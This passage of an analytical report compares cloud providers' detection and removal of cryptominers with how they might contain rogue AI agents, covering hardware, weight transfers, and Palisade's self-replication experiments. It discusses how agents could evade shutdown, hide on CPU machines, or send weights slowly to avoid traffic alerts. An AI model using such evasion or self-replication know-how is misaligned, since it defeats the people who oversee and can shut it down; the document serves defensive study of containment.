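# Cryptominers and rogue AI agents: how far the comparison holds for cloud providers trying to find and remove them

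## Why cryptominers are the comparison, and what the argument assumes

Cloud providers rent computers to customers, who run their own programs on them. Some programs run there without the paying customer's agreement. Cryptominers, which repeat a hash computation to try to earn cryptocurrency, are a long-standing example. Providers restrict cryptominers in their terms of service, sell services that detect them, and publish instructions for removing them.

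AI agents raise a newer version of the same problem. An agent consists of a trained AI model and ordinary software called a harness, which gives the model tools, stores its notes and supplies its next input. If an agent ran on cloud machines without authorisation from anyone responsible for it, the provider would have an unwanted program among many wanted ones. Some people expect the methods that work on miners to work on agents too. Miners and agents are alike in that both can use a lot of computing power, often at somebody else's expense, and both can start again on another machine.

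That expectation treats two jobs, spotting and eviction, as one. Spotting means recognizing that a particular workload is unwanted. Eviction means stopping the workload and closing the account or access through which it ran. A provider can succeed at one and fail at the other, so each difference between a miner and an agent needs to be checked against both.

### How a miner earns money

Most mining rests on a scheme called proof of work, which Sermchaiwong (2025), in *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*, describes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number that looks random. The miner takes a block of transactions, attaches an arbitrary value and computes the hash. If the result has a certain rare property, the miner collects a reward; if not, it changes the arbitrary value and tries again. For Bitcoin the rare property is that the hash must be smaller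 than a target number. A Bitcoin hash has 256 bits, so with a target $T$ each attempt succeeds with probability of about $T/2^{256}$, and success takes $2^{256}/T$ attempts on average. The attempts are independent of one another. A machine that has failed for a week is no closer to a reward than a machine that started a minute ago. (Some later currencies chose hash functions that also need a lot of memory, which takes away much of the advantage of specialised chips.)

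An ordinary machine would almost never find a valid hash on its own, so miners join pools, which divide the search among participants and share any reward. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle of a cryptojacker, a miner that runs on a machine without the owner's consent. The program arrives on the machine, often bundled with something harmless. It connects to a pool, commonly through a protocol called Stratum, and gives the operator's wallet address, where the earnings will go. Then, with no further action from the operator, it repeatedly fetches a task, computes hashes and sends back any valid result.

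### How defenders find one

The connection to the pool is the most convenient trace to look for. GuardDuty, the threat-detection service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), reads records of network traffic and of DNS queries, the lookups that turn a hostname into an IP address. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* documents high-severity alerts for any virtual machine that queries an IP address or domain name associated with cryptocurrency. AWS also advises customers to watch for traffic on ports that pools are known to use. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes similar monitoring, plus alerts for events that tend to come before mining, such as a service account key appearing on GitHub.

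But lists of known pools go out of date. Operators have moved to private pools and encrypted connections, and Park and colleagues conclude that fixed rules often fail against them. According to Sermchaiwong, network signals are easier to escape because an operator can change how a miner communicates with its pool without much trouble, whereas changing the hash computation would require revising the currency's protocol.

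That makes it better to look for the program itself. Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection runs from the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines. It scans a machine's memory right after the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that. It compares hashes of memory pages with those of known mining software and searches for patterns that mining programs contain, such as the constants that a proof-of-work algorithm uses. Because the scan happens outside the customer's machine, it needs no software inside it, and malware there has little chance to interfere. However, the service focuses on Linux miners, does not support Arm processors, and cannot read Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory.

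High processor load is the sign of cryptomining that most people think of first, but it is weak evidence by itself. AWS lists sustained CPU or GPU use that does not fit the customer's normal business as a sign, and *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, adds that such activity is most telling on a system that should be idle. Park and colleagues rebuilt an older detector that flags any process using more than 10% of the processor, and tested it on miners, some of which limited their own processor use. It caught about 74% of the samples from one group of miners and 68% from the other. A second detector, trained on patterns of processor use, had an F1 score of 98% when miners ran at half power or more, but 33% when they ran at a quarter of full power or less. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of miners caught.

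Park and colleagues instead built CryptoGuard, which monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. It first counts the calls on each virtual machine to identify suspicious machines, then examines the recent sequence of calls from each process on those machines to find the miner. On 123 real miner samples, its average F1 scores were 96.12% for the first step and 92.26% for the second, and the full procedure took about 85 seconds. Throttling had almost no effect on its performance.

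These numbers are good, but the test was easy. The samples date from the second half of 2021, and 100 of the 123 belong to a single family. For the first step, the researchers trained their classifiers on the first 168 seconds of the recordings and tested them on the last 90, so the score mostly measures recognition of programs that were already in the training data. The harmless programs were web servers and databases, with no long numerical jobs of the kind that customers run on GPU servers. A detector that wasn't trained on such jobs could easily misclassify them.

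Results in practice are more mixed. Park and colleagues mention a miner called WatchDog that operated undetected for two years, and *STRIKE* reports that cryptojacking often goes unnoticed for long periods.

### A miner on an AI gateway

A June 2026 case shows how much a defender can do with the pool connection alone. An AWS customer had a virtual machine running LiteLLM, open-source software that passes requests from a company's employees and applications to AI models. The machine also had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, where AWS hosts such models. On 12 June the security company Darktrace noticed that the machine was mining. According to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), the machine had downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an outside address that appeared to host XMRig, a widely available mining program. Minutes later it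 began connecting repeatedly to a mining pool.

The traffic was encrypted and used the same port as secure websites, so a single connection would not have stood out. Darktrace identified the miner from the traffic's destination, a mining pool, together with the number of connections and the lack of similar traffic from the same environment. Hardly anyone contacts a mining pool for a reason other than mining, so Darktrace could detect the miner without logs from inside the machine. Without those logs, it could not confirm how the intruder had got in or how the miner had started. Darktrace's analysts alerted the customer, and the machine was then shut down.

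Sean Malone, chief information security officer at BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that the security industry had been watching this pattern since at least 2018. The choice of target is newer, but it has recurred. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz left decoy AI services open to attack for 90 days and recorded both mining and credential theft.

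Darktrace's account, reproduced in KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, includes a second event that got less attention. On 13 June, somebody using a different identity in the same environment tried to list the models on Bedrock and to run one. Both attempts failed, and Darktrace found too little evidence to connect them with the miner. With no mining pool to look up, the suspicion rested on who was making the request, from where, and whether that account had done this before.

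### Where spotting and eviction come apart

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. Intruders with stolen credentials had miners running within ten minutes of first access. They set up groups of machines that could each grow from 20 to 999, some of them with GPUs. GuardDuty identified the activity from the destinations of the traffic and the unusual behaviour of the stolen accounts. Removal was harder because the intruders had changed a setting on every machine they launched, and victims had to reverse it before they could delete the machines. That change can also disrupt automated removal. The intruders had also created a new user account, so a victim who deleted only the miners would have left them with access.

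Spotting unwanted programs is harder because a provider may know exactly what a program is and still not know whether anyone objects to it. The GuardDuty documentation says that an alert about cryptocurrency traffic may be expected activity if the customer mines, and explains how to suppress it. AWS reduces this uncertainty by contract, requiring written approval for mining on its machines. It also bars mining on free tiers and trial credits, which are attractive to miners because the provider bears the cost.

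The record against miners depends heavily on a rule of this kind, which lets a provider treat any miner it finds as probably unwanted without asking what the miner is for. A general-purpose cloud could hardly write a similar rule for AI models.

### What a rogue AI workload would look like

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A rogue AI inference workload is inference that runs an agent acting without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one route to this, called rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power, evade shutdown, and keep running after the task they were deployed for has ended.

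An agent that a criminal runs on stolen machines falls outside the definition, because somebody is directing it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes the same distinction between self-replicating agents that people release on purpose and agents that replicate on their own initiative. The two may look identical to a provider. The paper cites the UK's AI Security Institute on the second kind. In 2025 the institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

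Such a workload could take three forms, and the comparison with miners fits them unequally well.

**Weights on a rented GPU.** The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. An agent, or an accomplice, opens an account, pays for a machine with a suitable processor and loads the weights onto it. The provider sees only a paying customer. The cost is modest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran two mid-sized models that each fit on one A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a larger model that needs two newer H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour.

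**Weights on a compromised GPU server.** The same files and computation run on a machine that someone else owns or rents. This case most resembles cryptojacking, because a victim gets the bill and has a reason to complain.

**A harness on a small machine.** Here the agent's software runs on any cheap computer and sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere, using a paid account or stolen credentials. Using stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense is called LLMjacking, and an attempt at it leaves traces like the failed Bedrock requests of 13 June. The small machine is not under heavy load and stores no model weights.

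*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as having replicated itself when it has deployed a working copy of its model weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines. An agent that runs its own model has to copy all three, but one that calls a hosted model can omit the weights, which are by far the largest part.

### The argument from precedent

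Put as an argument, the expectation goes roughly as follows. Providers keep miners down to a tolerable level; a rogue agent is also an unwanted program on a provider's machines; so providers can keep rogue agents down too. For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true of agents:

1. The unwanted workload is recognisable.
2. The provider is willing and able to remove it.
3. Removal costs the workload something.
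4. Return is slower than removal.

Miners are recognisable because they contact pools, run known code and resemble few legitimate workloads. A rogue agent's inference resembles the work of many customers, who rent GPUs to run models. The section "Telling a rogue agent's inference from a customer's" covers whether agents that carry their own weights can still be recognised, and "Agents that run on a small machine and call a model elsewhere" covers the same question for the rest. The hardware section comes before both because it determines which machines a provider would have to watch.

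Providers' willingness to remove miners from stolen machines has hardly been in question, because the customer wants the miner gone as much as the provider does. In the Darktrace case, a security company alerted its own client. But if an agent pays its rent on time, nobody has a bill to dispute. The section on removal and return discusses this problem. The section on small machines discusses whether providers are able to act when one company hosts the harness and another hosts the model.

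The third premise is weaker for miners than it may seem. Hash attempts do not build on one another, so a miner that loses its machine loses future income from that machine and almost nothing else. An agent might also lose a copy of its weights that took time to move, or its progress on a task that had been running for days. On this point, the comparison may understate what a provider can achieve. The sections "Model weights" and "Memory and long sessions" cover how large these losses are.

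To make the last premise exact, suppose that each running copy of a workload leads to $b$ new copies a day on average, and that a provider removes a fraction $r$ of the running copies each day. The number of copies shrinks when $b$ is smaller than $r$ and grows when $b$ is larger, however well the detector performs in laboratory tests. It is not obvious that providers remove miners fast enough to keep $b$ below $r$. The intruders of November 2025 needed ten minutes to get started, while a removal may have to wait for a person to read an alert, and Google Cloud warns that attackers often choose nights, weekends and holidays. The limit on miners is more likely the supply of fresh credentials and accounts. The section "Removal and return" is mainly about whether the same shortage would hold back an agent.

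*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rejects the conclusion. It claims that once an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective as a safety measure, which in effect denies that agents return more slowly than providers remove them. It adds that copies which better evade detection would crowd out the others. If that happened, agents would become harder to recognise over time. But supposing that an agent can replicate reliably assumes much of what is in dispute, because its reliability depends partly on how fast providers remove it.

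*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a different objection, that no single party could enforce a shutdown everywhere once such a population was loose. This is true of miners as well. Each provider removes the miners it finds on its own machines, but mining continues elsewhere. Park and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 million cryptojacking incidents in 2023. Miners are therefore a precedent for containment, and could not support a promise to eliminate rogue agents even if all four premises held. Containment is usually enough for miners because the harm from one that goes undetected is mostly financial.

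## Hardware: which machines can run a miner and which can run a capable model

Hardware could make agents that run on the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) easier to contain than miners. These models generally need costly GPUs, while miners are thought to run on almost any machine, so a provider could look for such agents only on its GPU machines. The argument is weaker for smaller models, which are improving quickly.

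### What a miner needs

The best machine for mining depends on the coin. Bitcoin's hash is a fixed sequence of operations, and chips built only for that sequence, called ASICs, compute it so efficiently that mining Bitcoin on a rented server is pointless. Cryptojackers therefore favour coins that ordinary processors can mine, especially Monero, whose hash function is RandomX.

RandomX's developers designed it for CPUs because, according to its design document, more people have access to a CPU and CPUs from different makers share more instructions than GPUs do. They also made the hash depend on a lot of memory. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) points out that ordinary computers have large pools of fast memory, whereas memory is expensive on an ASIC.

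To compute one hash, a miner generates a random program of 256 instructions and runs it 2,048 times. It then does the same with seven more programs, generating each from the output of the one before. Each run reads 64 bytes from an unpredictable place in a large table, so one hash takes 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 reads, or 1 MiB of data. The RandomX specification sets the table's size at 2,080 MiB, about 2.2 GB.

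A miner can also run without the table. In light mode it keeps a 256 MiB cache and recomputes each table entry when it needs one. This produces the same hashes much more slowly, because the designers meant light mode for checking other people's hashes and did not want anyone to mine with it. In the RandomX project's own benchmarks, an Intel Core i9-9900K, a fast desktop processor of its day, computes 5,770 hashes per second in fast mode and 1,160 in light mode. An old Core i3 with 4 GB of memory computes 510 in fast mode and 150 in light mode. A Raspberry Pi 3, a tiny computer with 1 GB, can only use light mode and computes 20.

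For efficient mining, the project recommends a 64-bit processor with built-in support for AES encryption, 2 MiB of the processor's largest cache for each mining thread, and at least 2.5 GiB of free memory. Most Intel and AMD processors made since 2011 should be suitable. Web browsers and most household gadgets don't meet these requirements, but nearly every cloud virtual machine does, except the smallest.

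A miner's average income is proportional to its hashing speed. The Raspberry Pi is about 290 times slower than the i9, so it earns about 1/290 as much, and there is no speed below which mining stops working. Because hash attempts are independent, an operator can also spread them over a thousand weak machines with almost no loss. A provider therefore can't safely ignore any part of its fleet, though some parts are hardly worth an intruder's time.

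### Mining on GPUs

The link between mining and CPUs is recent and may not last. GPU mining was common until September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using proof of work. Ethereum's hash also read from a large table, which had grown to about 5 GB by then, and a gaming card with 6 GB or more of memory could mine it well. GPU miners then lost their main source of income, and the coins they could still mine were worth far less.

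Some mining on GPUs has continued. In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, Tanana (2024) writes that attackers are moving to GPUs for the higher hash rates and wider choice of coins, and notes that demand for AI has made more GPUs available to them. His evidence for the shift is thin, since the incident counts he cites cover all kinds of cryptojacking. But the campaign AWS described in November 2025 included GPU machines.

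Tanana ran mining software on a desktop with an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. The miners used at least 85% of the GPU's processing time and 96% of its memory, and their load hardly varied, while that of games and 3D software was more uneven. A detector built on these differences caught 8 of 10 further mining configurations, missing two whose load varied. It also flagged one of five harmless programs, a benchmark that loads the card on purpose. None of the five was an AI model, and Tanana leaves open whether the method would work on a machine that is also training one. The test does show that a provider can't assume a fully loaded GPU is running a model.

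Specialised chips could also push Monero mining off ordinary CPUs. According to the preprint *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero Linking Privacy Upgrades Proof of Work Design*, dense mining machines such as Bitmain's Antminer X9 are the reason for a second version of RandomX. The new hash performs about 53% more operations than the old one, according to the developer SChernykh's February 2026 test notes, *RandomX v2 testing*. The notes list no change to the table's size, so a miner would still need about 2 GB of memory.

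### What a model needs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To work at a useful speed, the machine has to hold all of the model's weights in memory. For a model with $P$ parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) at $b$ bytes each:

$$\text{weight memory} = P \times b$$

A model with 27 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 54 GB, about 25 times as much as the RandomX table.

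The machine also needs room for the KV cache, the working memory that the model builds while reading a text. A model consists of layers, and in each layer it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read. It stores a separate pair for each of several "KV heads", and the length of each list is the head dimension. So:

$$\text{KV cache} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes}$$

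Suppose a model of this size has 64 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then adds 262,144 bytes to the key-value cache, and 100,000 tokens add about 26 GB. The weights take another 54 GB, so the two together fill an 80 GB A100. An agent that reads files, web pages and the output of its own tools can reach 100,000 tokens in one working session.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read its memory. To produce one token, the model has to read every weight that it uses for that token, so for a single stream of text:

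$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active weights}}$$

An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so with 54 GB of weights to read for each token, its ceiling is about 37 tokens per second. A server CPU with a bandwidth of about 300 GB per second has a ceiling between 5 and 6. Real systems run slower than these ceilings, and a long text lowers the ceiling because the model has to read the KV cache along with the weights. With 26 GB of cache, the ceiling falls to 25 tokens per second on the A100 and to less than 4 on the CPU.

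Five tokens per second is roughly the speed at which a person reads. At the ceiling speeds, an agent would need about seven and a half hours to write a million tokens on the A100 and 50 hours on the CPU, which could be acceptable if it were in no hurry. But the GPU can also read the weights once and use them for many streams at the same time, so an A100 can produce far more than 37 tokens per second in total for a group of agents working side by side. A CPU usually runs out of computing power with far fewer streams.

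Storing each weight in 4 bits rather than 16, known as quantisation, shrinks the example model to 13.5 GB and raises the ceilings to about 148 and 22 tokens per second. This routine technique reduces accuracy somewhat, more so at very low precision, but it lets a model of this size fit on a 24 GB card.

A model slows down much more than a miner when it has too little memory. In light mode, the processors in the RandomX benchmarks mine at between a third and a seventh of their normal speed. A model that doesn't fit in memory can read its weights from disk as needed, but a good disk delivers perhaps 5 GB per second, so the 54 GB model in the example would need about 11 seconds per token.

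An operator also cannot spread one model over many small machines as easily as hashing. Each machine could hold a few layers, but every token must then pass through all the machines in turn. With four machines and 20 milliseconds per transfer, the transfers alone limit the model to about 12 tokens per second. If the provider removes any one of the four, the whole model stops, at least until the operator finds a replacement, whereas a mining operation that loses one machine in four keeps three quarters of its income.

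### The largest open-weight models

The most capable downloadable models are far larger than 27 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in its layers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 896 experts in K3, of which 16 are active at a time, plus two that all tokens share. K3's weights use a 4-bit format, so they take up at least 1.4 TB. That is too much for a common type of AI server, whose eight H200 GPUs hold about 1.1 TB in total.

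GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 743 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, according to the *GLM-5.3* guide for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. At one byte per parameter, it fits on a single server with eight H200s. SemiAnalysis reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored it level with Kimi K3 in August 2026, although K3 has almost four times as many parameters. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, according to vLLM's *GLM5.3 Flash*. NVIDIA lists the H20, H200 and B200, all data-centre GPUs, as supported hardware for the Flash version.

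The table applies the formulas to these three models and to two of Alibaba's Qwen models, both of which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran on one A100. The last column assumes a server CPU with 300 GB per second of bandwidth and enough memory to hold the whole model.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Weights | GPU hardware | CPU ceiling, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
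| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion (all) | 54 GB at 2 bytes | one A100 | 5.6 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion (about 3 billion) | 70 GB at 2 bytes | one A100 | 50 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 320 GB at 1 byte | three or more H200s | 17 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion (39 billion) | 743 GB at 1 byte | eight H200s | 7.7 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1.4 TB at half a byte | more than eight H200s | 5.8 tokens/s |

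The KV cache takes additional memory, though newer designs keep it small. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. The KV cache formula therefore overstates the memory such a model needs for a long session.

### Models that a CPU can run

The last column shows a weakness in monitoring only GPUs. On a CPU, Kimi K3 has about the same ceiling as a model with a hundredth of its parameters, if the server has 1.4 TB of memory. Servers like that exist, mostly for large databases, but they are expensive and uncommon.

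Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matters more because its upper speed limit on a CPU, 50 tokens per second, is higher than the 27-billion-parameter model's limit on an A100. It also fits in an ordinary virtual machine with 32 GB of memory, since it takes up about 18 GB at 4 bits per weight.

Reading is slower than you would expect from these numbers. A model processes many tokens of a long input at once, so arithmetic speed limits it much more than memory bandwidth does. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 5.4 quadrillion operations to read 100,000 tokens. An A100 can do 312 trillion per second at best, so it would take at least 17 seconds. A CPU that sustains 5 trillion per second would take 18 minutes, or two minutes for a model with 3 billion active parameters. Server processors with built-in matrix units narrow the gap with the GPU.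 A single two-minute wait is tolerable, but agents read constantly, and every long document or log file adds another wait.

Activating few parameters also seems to make a model somewhat less capable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested whether models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and get a working copy of a model running there. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs well on a CPU, succeeded in 4 of 31 runs, compared with 16 of 48 for Qwen3.6-27B, which doesn't. With so few runs, the difference could be partly luck, and the servers had no additional defences.

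Overall size was a poor predictor of success in the same test. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, running alone on two H100s, succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, a lower rate than the 27-billion-parameter model achieved on one A100. The larger model belongs to an older generation, which probably explains part of its lower success rate. It also almost certainly ran in compressed form, because it would take up 244 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and two H100s hold 160 GB.

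### Small models improve each year

In the same experiments, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced a working copy in 4 of 31 runs, while its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced none in 25. The two models have the same number of parameters and ran on the same hardware. Newer models can therefore reduce the hardware an agent needs for a given task, even if the hardware on sale does not change.

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI compared the best models of each period with the best that fit on one top gaming card, using NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, as the reference. Models that fit on such a card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored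 in December 2024. By August 2025 the frontier model was GPT-5, which scored 85%.

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Limited memory is a further reason to expect a longer lag for agents. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and EXAONE would need 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it fits only after compression. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 16 GB and leaves 16 GB for everything else, which is room for about 60,000 tokens with a KV cache like the one in the earlier example. That is many times what a science question needs, but a long agent task might exceed it, and a benchmark of short questions would not reveal the problem.

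The estimate is also more than a year old, and newer figures show a shorter lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. That is the lag for an operator who can get an eight-GPU server or more. On these figures, an operator with one gaming card is not many months further behind.

Evidence from laptops points the same way, though less reliably. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results rose from 10 to 47. The later model fits only with many of its weights cut to about 2 bits, which may well have lowered its true score. The article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months assumes that a score of 20 means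 twice the intelligence of a score of 10, which nothing about the index supports. Still, the same laptop runs a much better model than it could two years earlier.

Osman (2026) expects the trend to continue, predicting in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 has the same architecture as GLM-5.3 and about 750 billion parameters. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for a KV cache. For the forecast to come true, a model less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.2 would have to perform as well. Osman has a commercial interest in local AI, but a gap of that order has closed before. In December 2024, o1 needed a data centre, and seven months later EXAONE nearly matched it on GPQA Diamond.

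### Where a provider would have to look

A provider knows which of its machines have GPUs without reading customer data. If rogue agents ran only on models like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the provider could limit its search to servers with eight or more GPUs, a small part of a general-purpose cloud. But a compressed model of about 30 billion parameters can run on almost every GPU machine, including older and cheaper ones with 24 GB of GPU memory. If only 3 billion of those parameters are active, the model can also run on ordinary virtual machines with 32 GB of memory, so hardware rules out very little.

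Even the narrowest hardware search only reduces the number of machines a provider has to check. Nearly everyone who rents an eight-GPU server runs AI models on it, so finding a model there, unlike finding a miner, gives the provider little reason for suspicion.

The effect of evicting a workload depends on how many other machines could run it. A workload is fungible if it runs equally well on many different machines, and RandomX miners come close to that. Mid-sized models are more fungible than their GPU requirement suggests. In one run of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.6-27B spread from an A100 in Canada to A100s in the United States and Finland and then to an H100 in India. The researchers had rented the four machines from Hyperstack, Spheron and JarvisLabs, none of which is among the largest clouds. They had set up each target with a GPU and a known weakness,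 so the run is evidence that the model works on all of these machines, but it is little evidence of how easily an agent would find them. If a provider removed every such agent from its own GPUs, other providers' GPUs could still run them.

Kimi K3 can run on fewer machines than a miner can. An operator who lost a server in the middle of a task would need another group of more than eight matching GPUs with fast connections between them, and time to move more than a terabyte of weights. A smaller model could pick up the task, because the harness stores the agent's notes separately, but it might not be good enough to finish, a risk that doesn't arise when a miner moves to a slower machine.

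If providers watched GPU machines closely, CPU machines would become the obvious place for a rogue agent to hide. The agent would work more slowly there and probably make fewer new copies per day ($b$ in the argument about precedent). But the provider would have many more machines to check, so the fraction of copies it removes each day ($r$) would fall too. It is hard to guess whether $b$ or $r$ would fall further, and the answer would change with each new generation of small models.

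An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere doesn't need a machine that can run the model. Its harness can run without a GPU and in less memory than a RandomX miner uses in fast mode, so a provider that monitored only GPU machines would miss it.

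## Model weights: moving and storing very large files

An agent that runs its own model has to get the weights onto every machine it uses. The mining software in the Darktrace case was 3.42 megabytes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that has copied itself between machines in tests, takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 35,000 times as much. A RandomX miner also needs a 2 GB table in memory, but it computes the table on the machine where it runs, so the table never crosses a network.

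Several security experts expect defenders to notice a transfer that large, though this depends on whose network the file crosses. If defenders do notice it, whether they learn anything from it depends mostly on whether the model is public.

### Palisade's replication experiment

The 119 GB figure comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which the AI safety group Palisade Research published in May 2026. For most of the break-in tests, the researchers set up two containers (isolated environments) on a single GPU server, one for the agent and one for a website with a security flaw.

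The target was undefended and already had suitable GPUs. An agent that exploited its one simple flaw found login details for the whole machine. The agent's instructions named the target and told it to replicate there, so the experiment measured ability and did not test whether a model would try this unprompted.

A run succeeded if the replica answered a request. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

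| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Weights reached the target | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |

Refusals greatly lowered the replication rate for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a replica in 7% of all its runs. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it can set up a public Qwen model on a weak server. The researchers had it install Qwen instead of copying itself because its own weights stay on servers that its developer, Anthropic, controls or rents.

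File size was not much of an obstacle for the newer models. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in all 27 runs in which it found them, but failed to start the model in 11 of those. Claude Opus 4, released a year before the experiment, found the files in 35 runs and moved them in only 8. Palisade attributes most late failures in the Qwen runs to transfers timing out or the agent running out of context space.

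These runs don't show whether anyone would notice the transfer. Both containers were on the same server, so the 119 GB never crossed a real network, and nobody was monitoring for it.

The files did cross the public internet in a separate test, which used the chain of four rented machines from Canada to India. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B completed the three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That is about 54 minutes per hop, within the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade gives as the usual range for one replication. But the test had no victim who could raise an alarm.

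### How long a transfer takes

Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. For a file of $S$ gigabytes on a connection of $R$ gigabits per second:

$$\text{seconds} = \frac{8S}{R}$$

For 119 GB this gives 952 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, or about 16 minutes. At 10 Gbit/s it gives 95 seconds.

| What moves | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
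| Mining software in the Darktrace case | 3.42 MB | 0.3 s | 0.03 s | 0.003 s |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 72 min | 7 min | 43 s |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 2.6 h | 16 min | 95 s |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 31 h | 3.1 h | 19 min |

Real transfers are slower, because a single long-distance connection seldom uses the line's full capacity and the receiving disk can limit the speed. Even so, the transfer was probably a small part of each hop in the chain. At 1 Gbit/s, Qwen3.6-27B's 54 GB would take 7 of the 54 minutes. The agent spent the rest breaking in, installing software and starting the model.

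That leaves a defender who notices the file as it finishes arriving some minutes, perhaps tens of minutes, before the new copy can do anything. An automatic response could act in that time, but a person reading alerts probably could not. Palisade contrasts its 30 to 60 minutes with the 10 days that, according to the security firm Mandiant, a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Mandiant's figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and most intruders don't move 100 GB on their first day.

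A defender who looks only for sudden peaks in traffic would miss a slow copy, such as 119 GB sent at 10 Mbit/s over 26 hours. The total sent to each destination over several days is a better measure.

### Company networks and GPU clouds

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* repeats an objection about file size that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, made to The Guardian. He said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every hacked machine would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He thought even a medium level of monitoring would make Palisade's results look far less scary. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that other experts were also sceptical, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network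 would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

Palisade's paper lists large file transfers among the signals a defender could observe when an agent replicates, but describes large model transfers as routine in machine-learning infrastructure. The agents also used several ordinary copying tools and sometimes downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models, so a detection rule written for one method would miss the others.

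I think the two sides have different networks in mind.

O'Reilly describes a company's internal network, where people send email, open documents and query databases. An office server that suddenly sends 119 GB to another server stands out, unless the company runs backups that way. The company's security team knows roughly what each machine is for and can ask its owner about anything strange.

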